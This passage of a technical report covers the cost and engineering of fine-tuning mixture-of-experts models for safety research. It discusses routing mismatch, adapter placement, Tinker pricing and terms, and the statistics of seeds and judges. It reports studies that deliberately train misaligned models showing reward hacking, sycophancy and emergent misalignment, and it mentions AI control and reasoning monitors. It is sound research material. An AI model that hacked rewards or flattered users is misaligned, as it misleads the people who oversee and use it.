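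Generation benefits less than training from the small active size. An engine generating one answer reads only the active weights for each token, about 7 GB. If it generates 64 answers at once and the router spreads tokens evenly, about 98% of the experts in each layer have at least one token to process. The engine then reads nearly all 60 GB at every step, as it would for a dense 30B model. Reinforcement learning on an MoE model therefore needs large generation batches to get the full benefit.

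### Expert parallelism

The experts in a single Kimi K2 layer take 34 GB in 16 bits. Sharding as in Ai2's 405B run would make every GPU assemble all of the layer's experts, although each token needs only eight. With expert parallelism, each GPU permanently holds some of the experts. GPUs send each token's vector to the GPUs that hold its chosen experts, which send back the results. In Jiang's layout for full fine-tuning, each training GPU holds experts from half the layers, three of the 384 in each.

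This exchange, known as all-to-all, happens in every MoE layer. A Kimi K2 vector has 7,168 numbers, or 14 KB in 16 bits. Sending it to eight experts and back in 60 layers, in both the forward and backward passes, moves:

14.3 KB × 8 × 2 × 60 × 2 = 27.5 MB per token

If a GPU trains on 4,096 tokens at a time, the transfers total 113 GB. At 50 GB per second, a typical speed between servers, they take about 2.3 seconds, while the computation takes 2 seconds at 40% utilization. Inside a server, at about 450 GB per second, the transfers take a quarter of a second. These are upper estimates, since some of a token's experts will be on its own GPU, but the difference in speed is why engineers try to keep the experts of one layer within a server. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller model whose 64 experts the team spread over groups of eight GPUs. During pretraining, the team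 also overlapped the transfers with computation.

Mind Lab trained Qwen3-235B, which has 22 billion active parameters, on 32 A800s (a version of the A100 for the Chinese market), splitting the experts eight ways and other matrices four ways. It used 16 more GPUs for generation. With LoRA, the model's score on AIME 2024 peaked at 96.7%, or 29 of 30 problems.

Routers don't distribute tokens evenly. If one GPU's experts receive twice the average number of tokens, the other GPUs wait for it in that layer. *Harnessing Routing Foresight for Micro-step-level MoE load balancing in RL Post-training* (2026) proposes giving each GPU spare slots for extra copies of experts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, loading a full set of ten experts takes 1.5 milliseconds, which fits within the 7.9 milliseconds that a layer takes to process 8,000 tokens.

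Pretraining usually adds a penalty to the loss for uneven routing, but keeping this penalty during fine-tuning can worsen results. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, trained adapters on three MoE models for mathematics and for classifying users' intent. The average score was 68.5% without the penalty, 66.8% with a coefficient of 0.001 and 58.6% with 0.1. The penalty may lower scores because some experts are more useful than others for narrow training data. For most safety experiments, slower training from uneven routing is a smaller problem than a penalty that changes what the model learns.

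### Where to put the adapters

Experts hold about 95% of Qwen3-30B-A3B's parameters, so adapters on the attention matrices alone leave most of the model unadapted. When Thinking Machines Lab tested this model, attention-only LoRA did clearly worse than LoRA on the experts, and using both did not improve results further. Li and colleagues found the same order with similar numbers of trained parameters. Average scores were 68.6% for experts alone, 67.0% for experts with attention and 61.7% for attention alone. Attention-only training also caused the largest drop on the general knowledge test MMLU-Pro, at 10.4 points, compared with 3.3 for experts alone and 1.8 for the combination.

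Thinking Machines Lab gave each expert its own adapter and divided the total rank by the number of active experts. In the Qwen model, each token uses eight experts per layer, so a total rank of 16 gives each expert's adapter rank 2. Very low ranks seem to be enough. In Li and colleagues' experiments, rank-1 adapters on every expert matrix scored 68.5%, and rank-2 adapters, which have about twice as many parameters, scored 69.1%.

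Without the division, expert adapters get large:

| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Trained parameters | Memory for training them |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 16, divided by eight on the experts | 117 million | 1.9 GB |
| Rank 16 on every expert | 843 million | 13.5 GB |
| Rank 32 on every expert | 1.7 billion | 27 GB |

Mind Lab's rank-16 adapter file for this model is 1.69 GB, which matches 843 million parameters at 2 bytes each, so Mind Lab did not divide the rank. On Kimi K2, rank 32 on every expert would require about 20 billion trained parameters and 330 GB. Dividing the rank by eight would reduce this to 2.7 billion and 43 GB. Jiang gives 32 billion parameters at rank 32, which is hard to reconcile with either figure. Jiang also describes a different placement, in which experts on the same shard share an adapter. If those adapters train separately, moving the run to a different number of GPUs could change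 the experiment by changing which experts share an adapter.

Adapter ranks therefore aren't comparable between MoE and dense models. Drake and Eberstadt's rank-32 adapters on the dense Qwen2.5-32B had 268 million parameters, about a sixth as many as undivided rank-32 adapters on this slightly smaller MoE model. Misalignment fell as rank rose in their experiment, so a team repeating it on an MoE model would need to report the number and placement of trained parameters as well as the rank.

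Many small adapters also slow down the software. The 1.69 GB adapter consists of 37,248 separate matrices and took 46 seconds to load into the generation engine, while merging it into the model and loading the full 61 GB took 402 seconds. Mind Lab later packed rank-1 adapters for the same model into 672 larger blocks, which made loading more than eight times as fast.

### Training on a 4-bit base

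QLoRA should be most useful for MoE models, because they have so many frozen weights relative to the arithmetic they do. But software support came late. Tools that compress a model to 4 bits usually look for ordinary matrix layers, so they can miss the experts in the many MoE implementations that store all of a layer's experts in one three-dimensional block. Once the experts are compressed, the engine and the trainer both need routines that multiply tokens by the right compressed expert and the right adapter. Even 16-bit adapters for MoE models were still in development when kalomaze described LoRA in Prime Intellect's training software.

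Patronus AI's *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground* describes such problems on a 744-billion-parameter model in Nvidia's 4-bit format. Nvidia's library kept a second, transposed copy of each weight matrix for the backward pass, so each weight took up 8 bits instead of 4. Serving the compressed model with adapters on the experts worked only with a specific combination of software components.

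Rounding can also change the routing, as in the earlier AWQ example. Models that learned to work with 4-bit weights during training should be less affected. Kimi K2 Thinking is released with 4-bit integer weights (Willison, 2025, *Kimi K2 Thinking*). The SGLang team, which develops a generation engine, reports that the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 stores its experts in a 4-bit floating-point format and keeps its router and attention at higher precision.

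LMSYS (2026), the organization behind that engine, used reinforcement learning to train a LoRA directly on the 4-bit version of Kimi K3. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 43.3% to 76.7% in 12 hours. xyzlabs, in *Orbit Claims Single-Node RL Post-Training for Trillion-Parameter AI Models*, reports that software from a Hong Kong university lab can run such training for trillion-parameter models on one server, also using a frozen low-precision base and 16-bit adapters.

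### When the trainer picks different experts

The small numerical differences between the generation engine and the trainer shift token probabilities only slightly in a dense model, but in an MoE model they can send a token through different weights. In Jiang's example, the engine scores expert 7 at 0.501 and expert 9 at 0.499, so it picks expert 7. The trainer scores the same experts at 0.498 and 0.502, so it picks expert 9.

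Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often the training and inference software choose different experts in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*. They had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 mathematics problems in the inference engine, then ran the same 20 million tokens through the training software. About 10% of router decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The average divergence between the two sets of token probabilities was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for a dense 8B model. Tokens with one probability more than twice the other were about ten times as common as in the dense model.

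These differences distort the update. The ratio ρ compares probabilities that partly come from different experts, so it no longer measures only how far the policy has moved. The gradient also goes to the experts that the trainer picked, even if others produced the answer. These errors can build up over many updates. In one run, training collapsed after 60 steps, by which time the two probabilities differed by more than a factor of two for over 10% of tokens. In stable runs, that share stayed below 0.01%. A researcher can log the share with little overhead and stop a failing run early.

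### Routing replay and GSPO

Rollout routing replay, or R3, is Ma and colleagues' remedy. The engine records which experts it used for every token and layer, and the trainer uses the same ones. The trainer still computes its own scores s for those experts and weights their outputs accordingly:

pₑ = exp(sₑ) / sum of exp(s) over the experts that the engine chose

The router can therefore still learn, and the divergence fell to 0.00075, close to the dense model's level.

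Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) changes the ratio instead. DeepSeek's formula has one ρ per answer, but common GRPO software calculates one per token, and a token that switches experts can have an extreme value. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a single ratio for an answer y of |y| tokens:

ρ = (π(y) / π_old(y))^(1/|y|)

Here π_old is the policy before the update. The answer's ratio is the geometric mean of its token ratios. If one token in a 10,000-token answer becomes twice as likely and the rest don't change, that token's ratio is 2, far outside GRPO's usual limit, but the answer's ratio is only 1.00007. GSPO therefore clips at much narrower limits, about 1.0004 in Ma and colleagues' runs.

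They compared these methods on two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each cell gives the best average score on four mathematics tests, with the step at which training collapsed in brackets. A dash means no reported run. Truncated importance sampling is the correction for engine differences described earlier, with very large weights capped:

| Method | Supervised model, 8 updates per batch | Supervised model, 1 update | Base model, 1 update |
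|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 48.8 (120) | 62.2 (60) | 61.7 (105) |
| GRPO, truncated importance sampling | – | 66.2 (105) | 69.2 |
| GSPO | 66.8 | – | – |
| GRPO, routing replay | 68.1 | 71.8 | 70.7 |
| GSPO, routing replay | 69.0 | – | – |

No run with replay collapsed. Replay also helped on software tasks, where plain GRPO reached 31.8% on SWE-bench Verified before collapsing after about 90 steps, while GRPO with replay reached 38.6%. GSPO's ratio can't help much with one update per batch, because it compares the trainer's old and new policies, which are then the same. The engine may still have used different experts from the trainer.

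Other teams have seen smaller benefits from replay. *Relax* (2026) found that it reduced the mismatch by about 38% on the same model, but the reward rose equally well without it. Jin, Wang and colleagues also trained this model in *Router Drift Control* (2026) and found that, with one update per batch, replay lowered the AIME 2024 score from 77.7% to 74.9% and left AIME 2025 almost unchanged. They argue that replay gives no gradient to experts that the current router would choose but the engine did not, so the update no longer fits the model's own routing.

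Jin and colleagues instead compare how often the engine and the trainer used each expert over a whole answer, and drop the 8% of answers with the largest differences. In asynchronous training, this method beat replay by 4.5 points on average. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a description of training software, also warns that replay may do little in asynchronous runs. However, dropping answers could bias a safety experiment if misbehaving answers tend to have unusual routing.

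Replay and GSPO may also work better together in asynchronous training. *Stale but Stable* (2026) reports AIME 2024 scores of 34.0% and 33.1% for GSPO with replay at two delays, and 31.8% and 29.6% for GRPO with replay. *What Broke & Why* recommends GSPO as the default after GRPO failed at step 10 on a 30B MoE model, but notes that GRPO can work with a low learning rate and enough rollouts. In a synchronous run, replay is worth using to protect against collapse, even if it doesn't raise the score.

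The time replay adds depends on the software. Ma and colleagues measured 3.5%, while *Relax* reports 32% in one system and 1.9% in its own. A faulty implementation can be worse than no replay. Jiang describes two bugs that made training use completely wrong experts. In one, the engine numbered all layers while the trainer numbered only those with experts. In the other, the engine recorded temporary copies of busy experts under the wrong numbers.

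### What fits on one server

Large open-weight models of late 2026 include Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Older ones such as gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-235B remain useful for research, as does *INTELLECT-3*, which Prime Intellect trained with asynchronous reinforcement learning. The table gives the memory before adapters and activations:

| Model | Total / active parameters | 4-bit base | 16-bit base | Full fine-tuning |
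|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-3 | 106B / 12B | 55 GB | 212 GB | 1,700 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117B / 5B | 60 GB | 234 GB | 1,870 GB |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B / 22B | 121 GB | 470 GB | 3,760 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 744B / 40B | 384 GB | 1,490 GB | 11,900 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T / 104B | 1,450 GB | 5,600 GB | 44,800 GB |

A lab with one server of eight H100s can fully fine-tune a 30B model and train 16-bit adapters on models up to Qwen3-235B. GLM-5.2 fits on that server in 4 bits, but reinforcement learning also needs memory for generation, for which Patronus AI used a second server. Kimi K3 would nearly fill a server of eight B200s before training began. The company Applied Compute found that Kimi K3 ran well in 4 bits on two servers of Nvidia's larger B300s, and would need four servers in 16 bits, even for generation alone.

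Larger runs are still expensive, even though only a small share of the model's parameters is active per token. Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale* reports training GLM-5 on software tasks with 28 servers of H200s, where each step of 256 rollouts took just under five minutes. At $6.88 per H200-hour, a step costs up to $128, or 50 cents per rollout, so 200 steps would cost about $25,700. DeepSWE spent a similar amount on GPUs, $27,600, to train a dense 32B model, but ran twice as many rollouts.

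### Safety experiments on these models

The reward-hacking studies by Khursheed and colleagues and by Yudelson and Ivanov both used MoE models. Routing mismatch is one possible source of the wide variation between Khursheed and colleagues' repeated runs. If it destabilizes one condition more than another, the training software could cause a difference in hack rates that looks like an effect of the constitution under test. Comparing conditions by their share of tokens with large probability differences would help rule that out.

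MoE models can also be used for auditing. *LoRAcle* is a rank-256 adapter on Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B that takes the weight changes from another fine-tuned model and describes what that model learned, without running it. It was tested on 181 fine-tuned models that were not in its training data. Such a tool could check AuditBench-style adapters for hidden behaviour, but the weight changes it takes as input depend on where the adapters are placed and how they divide the rank, so it would need testing on each new placement.

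## Renting the training loop: Tinker and its competitors

Mind Lab needed 64 GPUs to train Kimi K2, as well as engineers who could debug the routing of experts. Thinking Machines Lab, which published *LoRA Without Regret*, sells a service called Tinker that manages the GPUs and handles this engineering. Tinker launched in October 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The researcher writes the training loop in Python and runs it on an ordinary computer without a GPU. The company's GPUs do the training and text generation, and the researcher pays by the token.

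### The basic calls

The main documentation page, Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, and the more detailed Thinking Machines Lab's *TrainingClient* describe these calls:

| Call | What the company's GPUs do |
|---|---|
| `forward_backward` | Run a batch through the model and add up the adapter's gradients |
| `optim_step` | Update the adapter with AdamW, at the learning rate the researcher sends |
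| `sample` | Generate answers |
| `save_state` | Store a checkpoint from which training can resume |
| `save_weights_and_get_sampling_client` | Pass the new weights to the text-generation engine |

For one step of the GRPO run worked out earlier, the researcher's script requests eight answers to each of 64 prompts, scores them and computes the advantages. It sends the answers and advantages back with `forward_backward`, calls `optim_step`, and then gives the engine the new weights. By default, the engine keeps the same weights until the script replaces them. For asynchronous training, the researcher can choose a sampler that switches to newer weights as they arrive.

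Researchers can also write their own loss function, as long as it depends only on the log probabilities of tokens. If ℓₜ is the log probability of token t, the gradient of any such loss L is:

∇L = Σ (∂L/∂ℓₜ) ∇ℓₜ

The researcher's computer can compute the first factor, which is one number per token, while the server computes the second, which requires the model. PPO, DPO and SimPO all fit this form, but Coalson and Hong's refusal training does not, because it removes a direction from the model's activations during training.

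### Sharing one base model

Thinking Machines Lab uses LoRA so that many training runs can share one pool of GPUs. For an input x from customer c, a layer computes:

Wx + (α/r)B_c A_c x

The large matrix W is the same for every customer and only the small matrices A and B differ, so the GPUs can multiply W by many customers' tokens at once. On a model of Kimi K2's size, the frozen weights take 2,080 GB in 16 bits, and a rank-32 adapter with the rank divided among the active experts takes about 43 GB. Ten customers sharing the base would need about 2,500 GB, compared with 21,000 GB for ten separate copies. Full fine-tuning for all ten would take 166,000 GB, because each customer changes W.

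Sharing also reduces idle time, because the GPUs can work for somebody else while one researcher's script scores answers. It makes generation more efficient too, since the GPUs can produce tokens for several customers each time they read the weights.

### Prices in November 2026

Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* listed these prices, in dollars per million tokens, on November 13, 2026. Prefill means processing a prompt before generating an answer. The last column shows what the earlier 200-step run of 102,400 answers, each 2,000 tokens long, would cost at these prices, excluding the prompts.

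| Model | Total / active parameters | Prefill | Sampling | Training | 200-step run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8B / 8B | 0.195 | 0.60 | 0.44 | $213 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117B / 5B | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.737 | $323 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35B / 3B | 0.45 | 1.335 | 1.177 | $514 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27B / 27B | 0.70 | 5.595 | 4.103 | $1,990 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1T / 32B | 2.205 | 5.49 | 4.84 | $2,120 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8T / 104B | 6.00 | 25.00 | 32.00 | $11,700 |

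The company prices mixture-of-experts models by their active parameters, which is why the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 costs little more than a dense 27B model. But prices only roughly follow parameter count. Training Qwen3.5-9B costs $1.463 per million tokens, over three times as much as the slightly smaller Qwen3-8B. A higher context limit can also raise the price. Training Kimi K2.6 costs $4.84 per million tokens for the version that accepts 32,000 tokens and $15.40 for the version that accepts 128,000.

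### Two bills, compared with rented GPUs

Supervised fine-tuning of Kimi K2.6 on 10 million tokens costs $48 on Tinker. The computation itself would take 1.4 H100-hours at 40% utilization, or $4, but 16-bit LoRA on this model needs four servers, which together cost $96 an hour. $48 would rent them for 30 minutes, which is less than the 35 minutes needed just to download the weights at 1 GB per second.

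Tinker is cheaper for a single run, but a team with enough experiments to keep four servers busy would spend less by renting them. Renting breaks even at about 20 million training tokens per rented hour, which requires only about 3.5% average utilization.

Tinker is poor value for supervised training of a dense model that fits on one GPU. On Qwen3.8-27B, the same 10 million tokens cost $41 on Tinker and $3.40 on one rented H100 at 40% utilization. Even if the rented run took three times as long and needed another hour of setup, it would cost about $13. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, estimates that Tinker costs two to four times as much as raw GPU time for small models. Huynh writes for a company that rents out GPUs, but the estimate is not unfair to Tinker, since the calculation used here for Qwen3.8-27B shows Qwen3-8B costing 4.4 times as much on Tinker.

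The comparison for reinforcement learning depends on the length of the answers. These figures compare Tinker's Qwen3-8B with the earlier estimates for Llama 3.1 8B on eight H100s:

| 200-step run | Tinker | Rented H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens per answer | $213 | $60 |
| The same, with one answer of 32,768 tokens per step | $219 | $495 |
| 16,000 tokens per answer | $1,700 | $1,340 |

On rented GPUs, all eight cards must wait for one very long answer to finish, while a Tinker customer pays only for the answer's extra tokens, about $6 over the whole run. Longer answers also slow generation on rented GPUs, but Tinker's price per sampled token stays the same. Customers can easily overlook Tinker's charge for prompts, which would add up to $13 at 200 tokens each, and its charge for computing a reference model's probabilities. That forward pass costs as much per token as training, or $90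 for the run with short answers.

Agents add a different cost because the model rereads its transcript at every turn, for a total of 784,000 tokens in the earlier example of 50 turns and 32,000 tokens. Tinker charges a fifth of the prefill price for cached tokens, so on Qwen3-8B this rereading costs 3.1 cents if everything is cached and 15 cents if nothing is. Generation and training add at most 3.3 cents. With perfect caching, the session costs about 6.4 cents, close to the 7.6 cents of GPU time estimated from Gao and colleagues' measurements for an 8B agent. Neither figure includes the cost of containers.

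### Together, Fireworks, Baseten and OpenRL

Several competitors have copied Tinker's calls, which makes it easier to move an experiment between services. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* describes a Tinker-compatible loop with one added call for synchronizing weights. The service offers both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and the researcher chooses between them when opening a training session, according to Together AI's *API Reference*. Together AI lists Qwen, GLM and Kimi among its supported model families.

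For researchers who don't need their own training loop, Together AI also runs managed jobs for supervised and preference training, again with either method. It no longer offers per-token pricing for running customers' adapters, so researchers rent a dedicated deployment of the base model and can attach several adapters to it. This would suit a study like AuditBench, which compares many adapters on one base, but the deployment costs money even when nobody is querying it.

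Fireworks AI uses Tinker's own Python types in its training software. Baseten's Loops product offers nearly the same calls as Tinker for LoRA training. It also includes a helper for logging the divergence between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities, which is useful for reinforcement learning on mixture-of-experts models.

*Model fine-tuning on Kubernetes* (Anthony, 2026) describes Google's OpenRL as a training API that a team installs on its own Kubernetes cluster. Google released a research preview in June 2026 and has since donated the project to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source infrastructure software. Like Tinker, OpenRL separates the researcher's loop from the software that manages the GPUs, but the team still pays for idle hardware and needs someone to run the cluster. A team that wants to do full fine-tuning would need to check whether OpenRL supports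 it.

### What the researcher gives up

Tinker trains adapters only. In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab listed full fine-tuning among the features it expected to add, but Tinker still doesn't support it, according to the current documentation. The company justifies training only adapters with the results of *LoRA Without Regret*. Its *LoRA Primer* advises using at least as many adapter parameters as there are answer tokens in the training data. At the default rank of 32, a Qwen3-8B adapter has about 87 million parameters, so capacity is rarely a concern for safety experiments. Side effects that depend on the training method are a bigger concern, such as the misalignment Drake and Eberstadt found with LoRA but not with full fine-tuning. Researchers can't test for such effects on Tinker alone, but they can on Together's service, which offers both methods.

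None of the documented training calls returns activations. The description of `forward_backward` lists gradients among its outputs, but the examples read only the loss and some metrics, so anyone who needs gradients should check that the call returns them before designing a study around them. After training, the researcher can download the adapter, attach it to the public weights and inspect the model on other GPUs. This costs a few dollars for an 8B model, but for Kimi K2.6 it requires the four servers that the researcher was trying to avoid.

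The researcher also can't choose the number format or the GPU routines, because the training calls have no setting for them. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allows the company to change the service's functionality at any time without notice, so two runs a month apart could differ for reasons the researcher can't see. Interleaving the experimental and control runs, instead of finishing one condition first, protects the comparison. The terms also forbid benchmarking the service, so publishing a test of its numerical accuracy might need permission.

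Replication is harder still because Thinking Machines Lab retires models, and in *Model Deprecations* it advises customers not to depend on any specific one. On June 12, 2026, it retired every Llama model, including the Llama 3.3 70B used in AuditBench and the Llama 3.1 8B it had used for *LoRA Without Regret*. It recommended Qwen3.6-27B as one replacement for the 70B model, but then scheduled that replacement for retirement on October 23. Adapters that researchers have already downloaded still work with the public weights, but repeating the training requires other hardware.

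### Permission to train a misaligned model

Tinker's terms prohibit any use that promotes hatred, violence or harm, and any use that the company considers "harmful or objectionable (in our sole discretion)". That wording could plausibly cover a model trained to praise Nazi ideology, or one that learns to do so from insecure code. The terms don't explicitly ban deliberately misaligned models, but they don't exempt safety research either. The company may review customers' data and outputs, and it can suspend an account immediately.

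Customers who lose their account could also lose their models. They normally have 30 days after termination to download their data, but the company does not promise this when it ends the contract over a breach. Anyone training a model organism should download each adapter as soon as the run finishes.

The company's own Inkling models have stricter rules. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids removing a model's safeguards in order to generate prohibited content. Researchers do something close to this when they test whether safeguards survive fine-tuning.

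In practice, Thinking Machines Lab seems to welcome this research. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* invites proposals on emergent misalignment, reward hacking and adversarial fine-tuning. That is good evidence that the company would not object to a careful experiment, but it does not change the contract. Written permission before the first run would settle whether the experiment is allowed.

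### Safety studies and research credits

Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organization, was among Tinker's first users. It trained Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning on tasks in AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they are trying to cause harm. Tinker was free at the time, so today's costs can't be estimated from what Redwood paid. The 200-step run in the price table would cost $1,990 on Qwen3.8-27B, the closest dense model now available.

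Other safety researchers have used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to include a closed model in their experiments. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used it to train GPT-4.1, and used the Axolotl training framework to train two open-weight models with rank-32 LoRA. OpenAI's service chose the training settings for GPT-4.1 automatically, so differences between it and the open-weight models could partly come from how they were trained. Tinker lets researchers choose the learning rate and the loss.

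A small supervised experiment is affordable on either kind of hardware. Training Qwen3.8-27B on Betley and colleagues' 6,000 insecure-code examples, about 2.4 million tokens, would cost $10. Sampling 800 test answers at 600 tokens each, the maximum in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, would add $2.70. Similar training runs on a rented GPU cost $1 to $4.

Reinforcement learning studies need much larger budgets. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) used over 240 runs on H100s and H200s, at an average of about $100 each. Each experiment generally used four GPUs, one just for the model that monitored the reasoning. The researchers estimated that the whole project cost $40,000 to $50,000, so roughly $16,000 to $26,000 went on tests and exploratory runs that they left out of the paper.

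Thinking Machines Lab's safety grants provide up to $50,000 in Tinker credits, though applications closed on September 25, 2026. The *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) require recipients to get written approval before publishing work that uses the company's materials or mentions the company. Recipients also let the company train its models on their papers and datasets, whereas it promises ordinary Tinker customers not to train on their data. Government employees outside universities can't apply, which would rule out staff of the UK AI Security Institute. The credits expire after 12 months.

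Thinking Machines Lab also offers general research grants starting at $5,000, enough for 23 of the 200-step runs on Qwen3-8B with 2,000-token answers. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has made 77 smaller grants totalling over $50,000, mostly to people on its courses. The average grant, about $650, would pay for three such runs on Tinker or, if nothing went wrong, ten on rented GPUs.

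## Seeds and sweeps: the UK AI Security Institute's 108 misaligned models

Most of the prices so far are for a single run, but a single run rarely settles a question about behaviour, because two models trained on the same data with the same settings can turn out differently if their seeds differ. Africa and Mani (2026) allowed for this in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a UK AI Security Institute study, by training 108 misaligned models. They used five seeds for each combination of model and fault for models from 7B to 20B, but had only enough computing time for one seed at 70B.

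### What the 108 models showed

Consistency training teaches a model to give consistent answers, for example across several samples or several wordings of a question. Africa and Mani studied how it affects a model that is already misaligned. They used rank-32 LoRA to give seven base models one of four faults: emergent misalignment, reward hacking, sycophancy (confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem) or a spurious correlation (rating a restaurant review as positive because it mentions ambiance).

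5 models × 4 faults × 5 seeds + 2 models × 4 faults × 1 seed = 108

They then applied up to seven consistency methods to each. In five of them, the model answers new prompts, a rule selects, filters, scores or revises the answers, and the model trains on the result. The other two train the model to respond in the same way with and without a cue that invites the fault. The table gives the share of runs in which misalignment fell:

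| Fault | All runs | Five answer-based methods, 7B to 20B | The same methods, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% of 160 | 61% | 10 of 10 |
| Reward hacking | 63% of 175 | 58% | 0 of 10 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% of 173 | 46% | 9 of 10 |
| Sycophancy | 25% of 174 | 24% | 4 of 10 |

Consistency training usually reduced emergent misalignment and reward hacking but usually made sycophancy worse. Africa and Mani ran a control in which the model trained on its own most likely answers, with no selection. Reward hacking fell in 70% of those runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, so much of the improvement probably comes from training on text the model wrote itself. Sycophancy barely changed in the control but rose by 4.2 to 7.8 points on average under four of the five answer-based methods.

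The significance tests overstate the certainty of these results because they treat the 174 sycophancy runs as independent. Those runs start from at most 27 misaligned models, which come from seven base models. The base model made a large difference. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and fell by 0.2 on the instruct version.

### Runs where the misalignment did not take

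Africa and Mani left out runs in which the first stage of training had failed to make the model misaligned, because the second stage had nothing to change. They also dropped a fifth fault, which relied on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from data that seem unrelated to it. Fewer than 20% of 25 attempts worked. At that rate, five usable models would take at least 25 training runs, and a budget has to include the failed ones.

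Leaving out failed runs is reasonable, but it can bias the results toward improvement. If a run stays in the study because its first score was high, its next score will tend to be lower even if training changed nothing. The control runs have the same bias, so comparing each method with the control is safer than comparing a model's later score with its first.

### What one seed leaves unknown at 70B

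Reward hacking increased in all ten 70B runs, by an average of 23.0 points. If the runs were independent and the training had no effect, the chance of all ten moving in the same direction would be 1 in 512. But the ten runs apply five methods to each of two models. If a chance event in a model's first stage of training makes it respond the same way to all five methods, the study has only two independent results, which would move in the same direction half the time by chance.

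The 70B models also trained at a lower learning rate and for more passes over the data, so model size is not the only difference. For reward hacking, one appendix gives 10 passes at 70B and 5 for the smaller models, while another gives 20 at 70B and 3 for the smaller models. Africa and Mani call the 70B results exploratory. More seeds would show whether the reversal repeats, but separating the effect of model size from that of the training settings would take further runs.

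Each small-model run used two H200s. With ten running at once, 100 runs took 6 to 12 hours, or 120 to 240 GPU-hours in total. A 70B run needed twice as many GPUs for about three times as long, so the whole study took roughly 1,000 to 2,000 GPU-hours and would cost $3,000 to $6,000 at the H100 price. Four more seeds at 70B would have added about 1,300 to 2,400 GPU-hours ($3,900 to $7,200), more than doubling the cost.

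### Answers, seeds and judges

A measured misalignment rate has three sources of noise. The easiest to calculate is the sampling of answers. If a model gives a misaligned answer with probability p, the standard error of the rate over n answers is:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For 3.4% of 800 answers, close to the rate that Drake and Eberstadt found with LoRA, the standard error is √(0.034 × 0.966/800), or 0.64 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 2.1% to 4.7%. That interval applies to one trained model on one set of questions. A second model trained with another seed could have a true rate well outside it.

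Drake and Eberstadt's results give a rough idea of the spread between seeds. Their 95% interval for the effect of insecure code under LoRA ran from 0.8 to 6.3 points over four seeds. Sampling error on 3,200 answers would account for only about 0.6 points either way. If differences between seeds account for the rest, the rates of individual runs had a standard deviation of about 3 points.

Let σ be the standard deviation between seeds and s the number of seeds, with n answers from each. The standard error of the average rate is then:

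√((σ² + p(1 − p)/n)/s)

More answers shrink only the second term. With σ at 3 points and p at 3.4%:

| Seeds | Answers per seed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 3.1 points |
| 1 | 80,000 | 3.0 points |
| 5 | 160 | 1.5 points |
| 5 | 800 | 1.4 points |

Spreading the same 800 answers over five models trained with different seeds halves the error, while sampling a hundred times as many answers from one model hardly changes it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* used one seed throughout for lack of computing time. Its uncertainty estimates therefore don't cover the full variation between training runs, and some of the differences it found between models may be due to chance.

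The judge is the remaining source. If it misses a share m of misaligned answers and wrongly flags a share f of the others, the measured rate is:

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

With m at 10% and f at 1%, a true rate of 3.4% appears as 4.0% and a true rate of zero appears as 1.0%, so the difference between the two models shrinks from 3.4 points to 3.0. A judge that has the same error rates on both models can hide an effect but can't create one. If f is 2% for one model and 1% for the other, perhaps because one writes in a more confident tone, two harmless models appear to differ by a point, and more answers or seeds would not correct this.

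The best check on the judge is to have people label a sample of answers from every condition. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, the judge agreed with a human on 88% to 96% of answers, depending on the task, and its scores correlated at 0.87 with a second judge's. That is accurate enough to measure misalignment rates of 20% or 40%, but not to distinguish 3% from 1%.

A cheaper check is to move the cut-off, the score below which an answer counts as misaligned. When Africa and Mani raised it from 20 to 40 for emergent misalignment, the average reduction grew from 1.6 to 6.7 points, but misalignment still fell in at least 96% of the 75 runs they tested. They don't explain why that share is so much higher than the 61% in their main results. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), which used three seeds per experiment, also found that the cut-off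 changed the rates but not the overall pattern. So the direction of an effect is easier to trust than its size. Moving the cut-off doesn't test for bias in the scores themselves.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

Suppose two conditions have the same spread σ between seeds and a true difference of d. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about:

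16(σ/d)² + 1 seeds

The table uses three spreads from experiments. The 3-point spread comes from the insecure-code LoRAs. The spread of about 7.5 points is the standard deviation across Kazakov and Javat's three full fine-tuning runs on hard mathematics. The 14-point spread is an upper estimate for the consistency method that reduced reward hacking most, after removing differences between base models.

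| Spread between seeds | 3-point difference | 5 points | 10 points | 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 17 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 7.5 points | 101 | 37 | 10 | 4 |
| 14 points | 350 | 127 | 33 | 9 |

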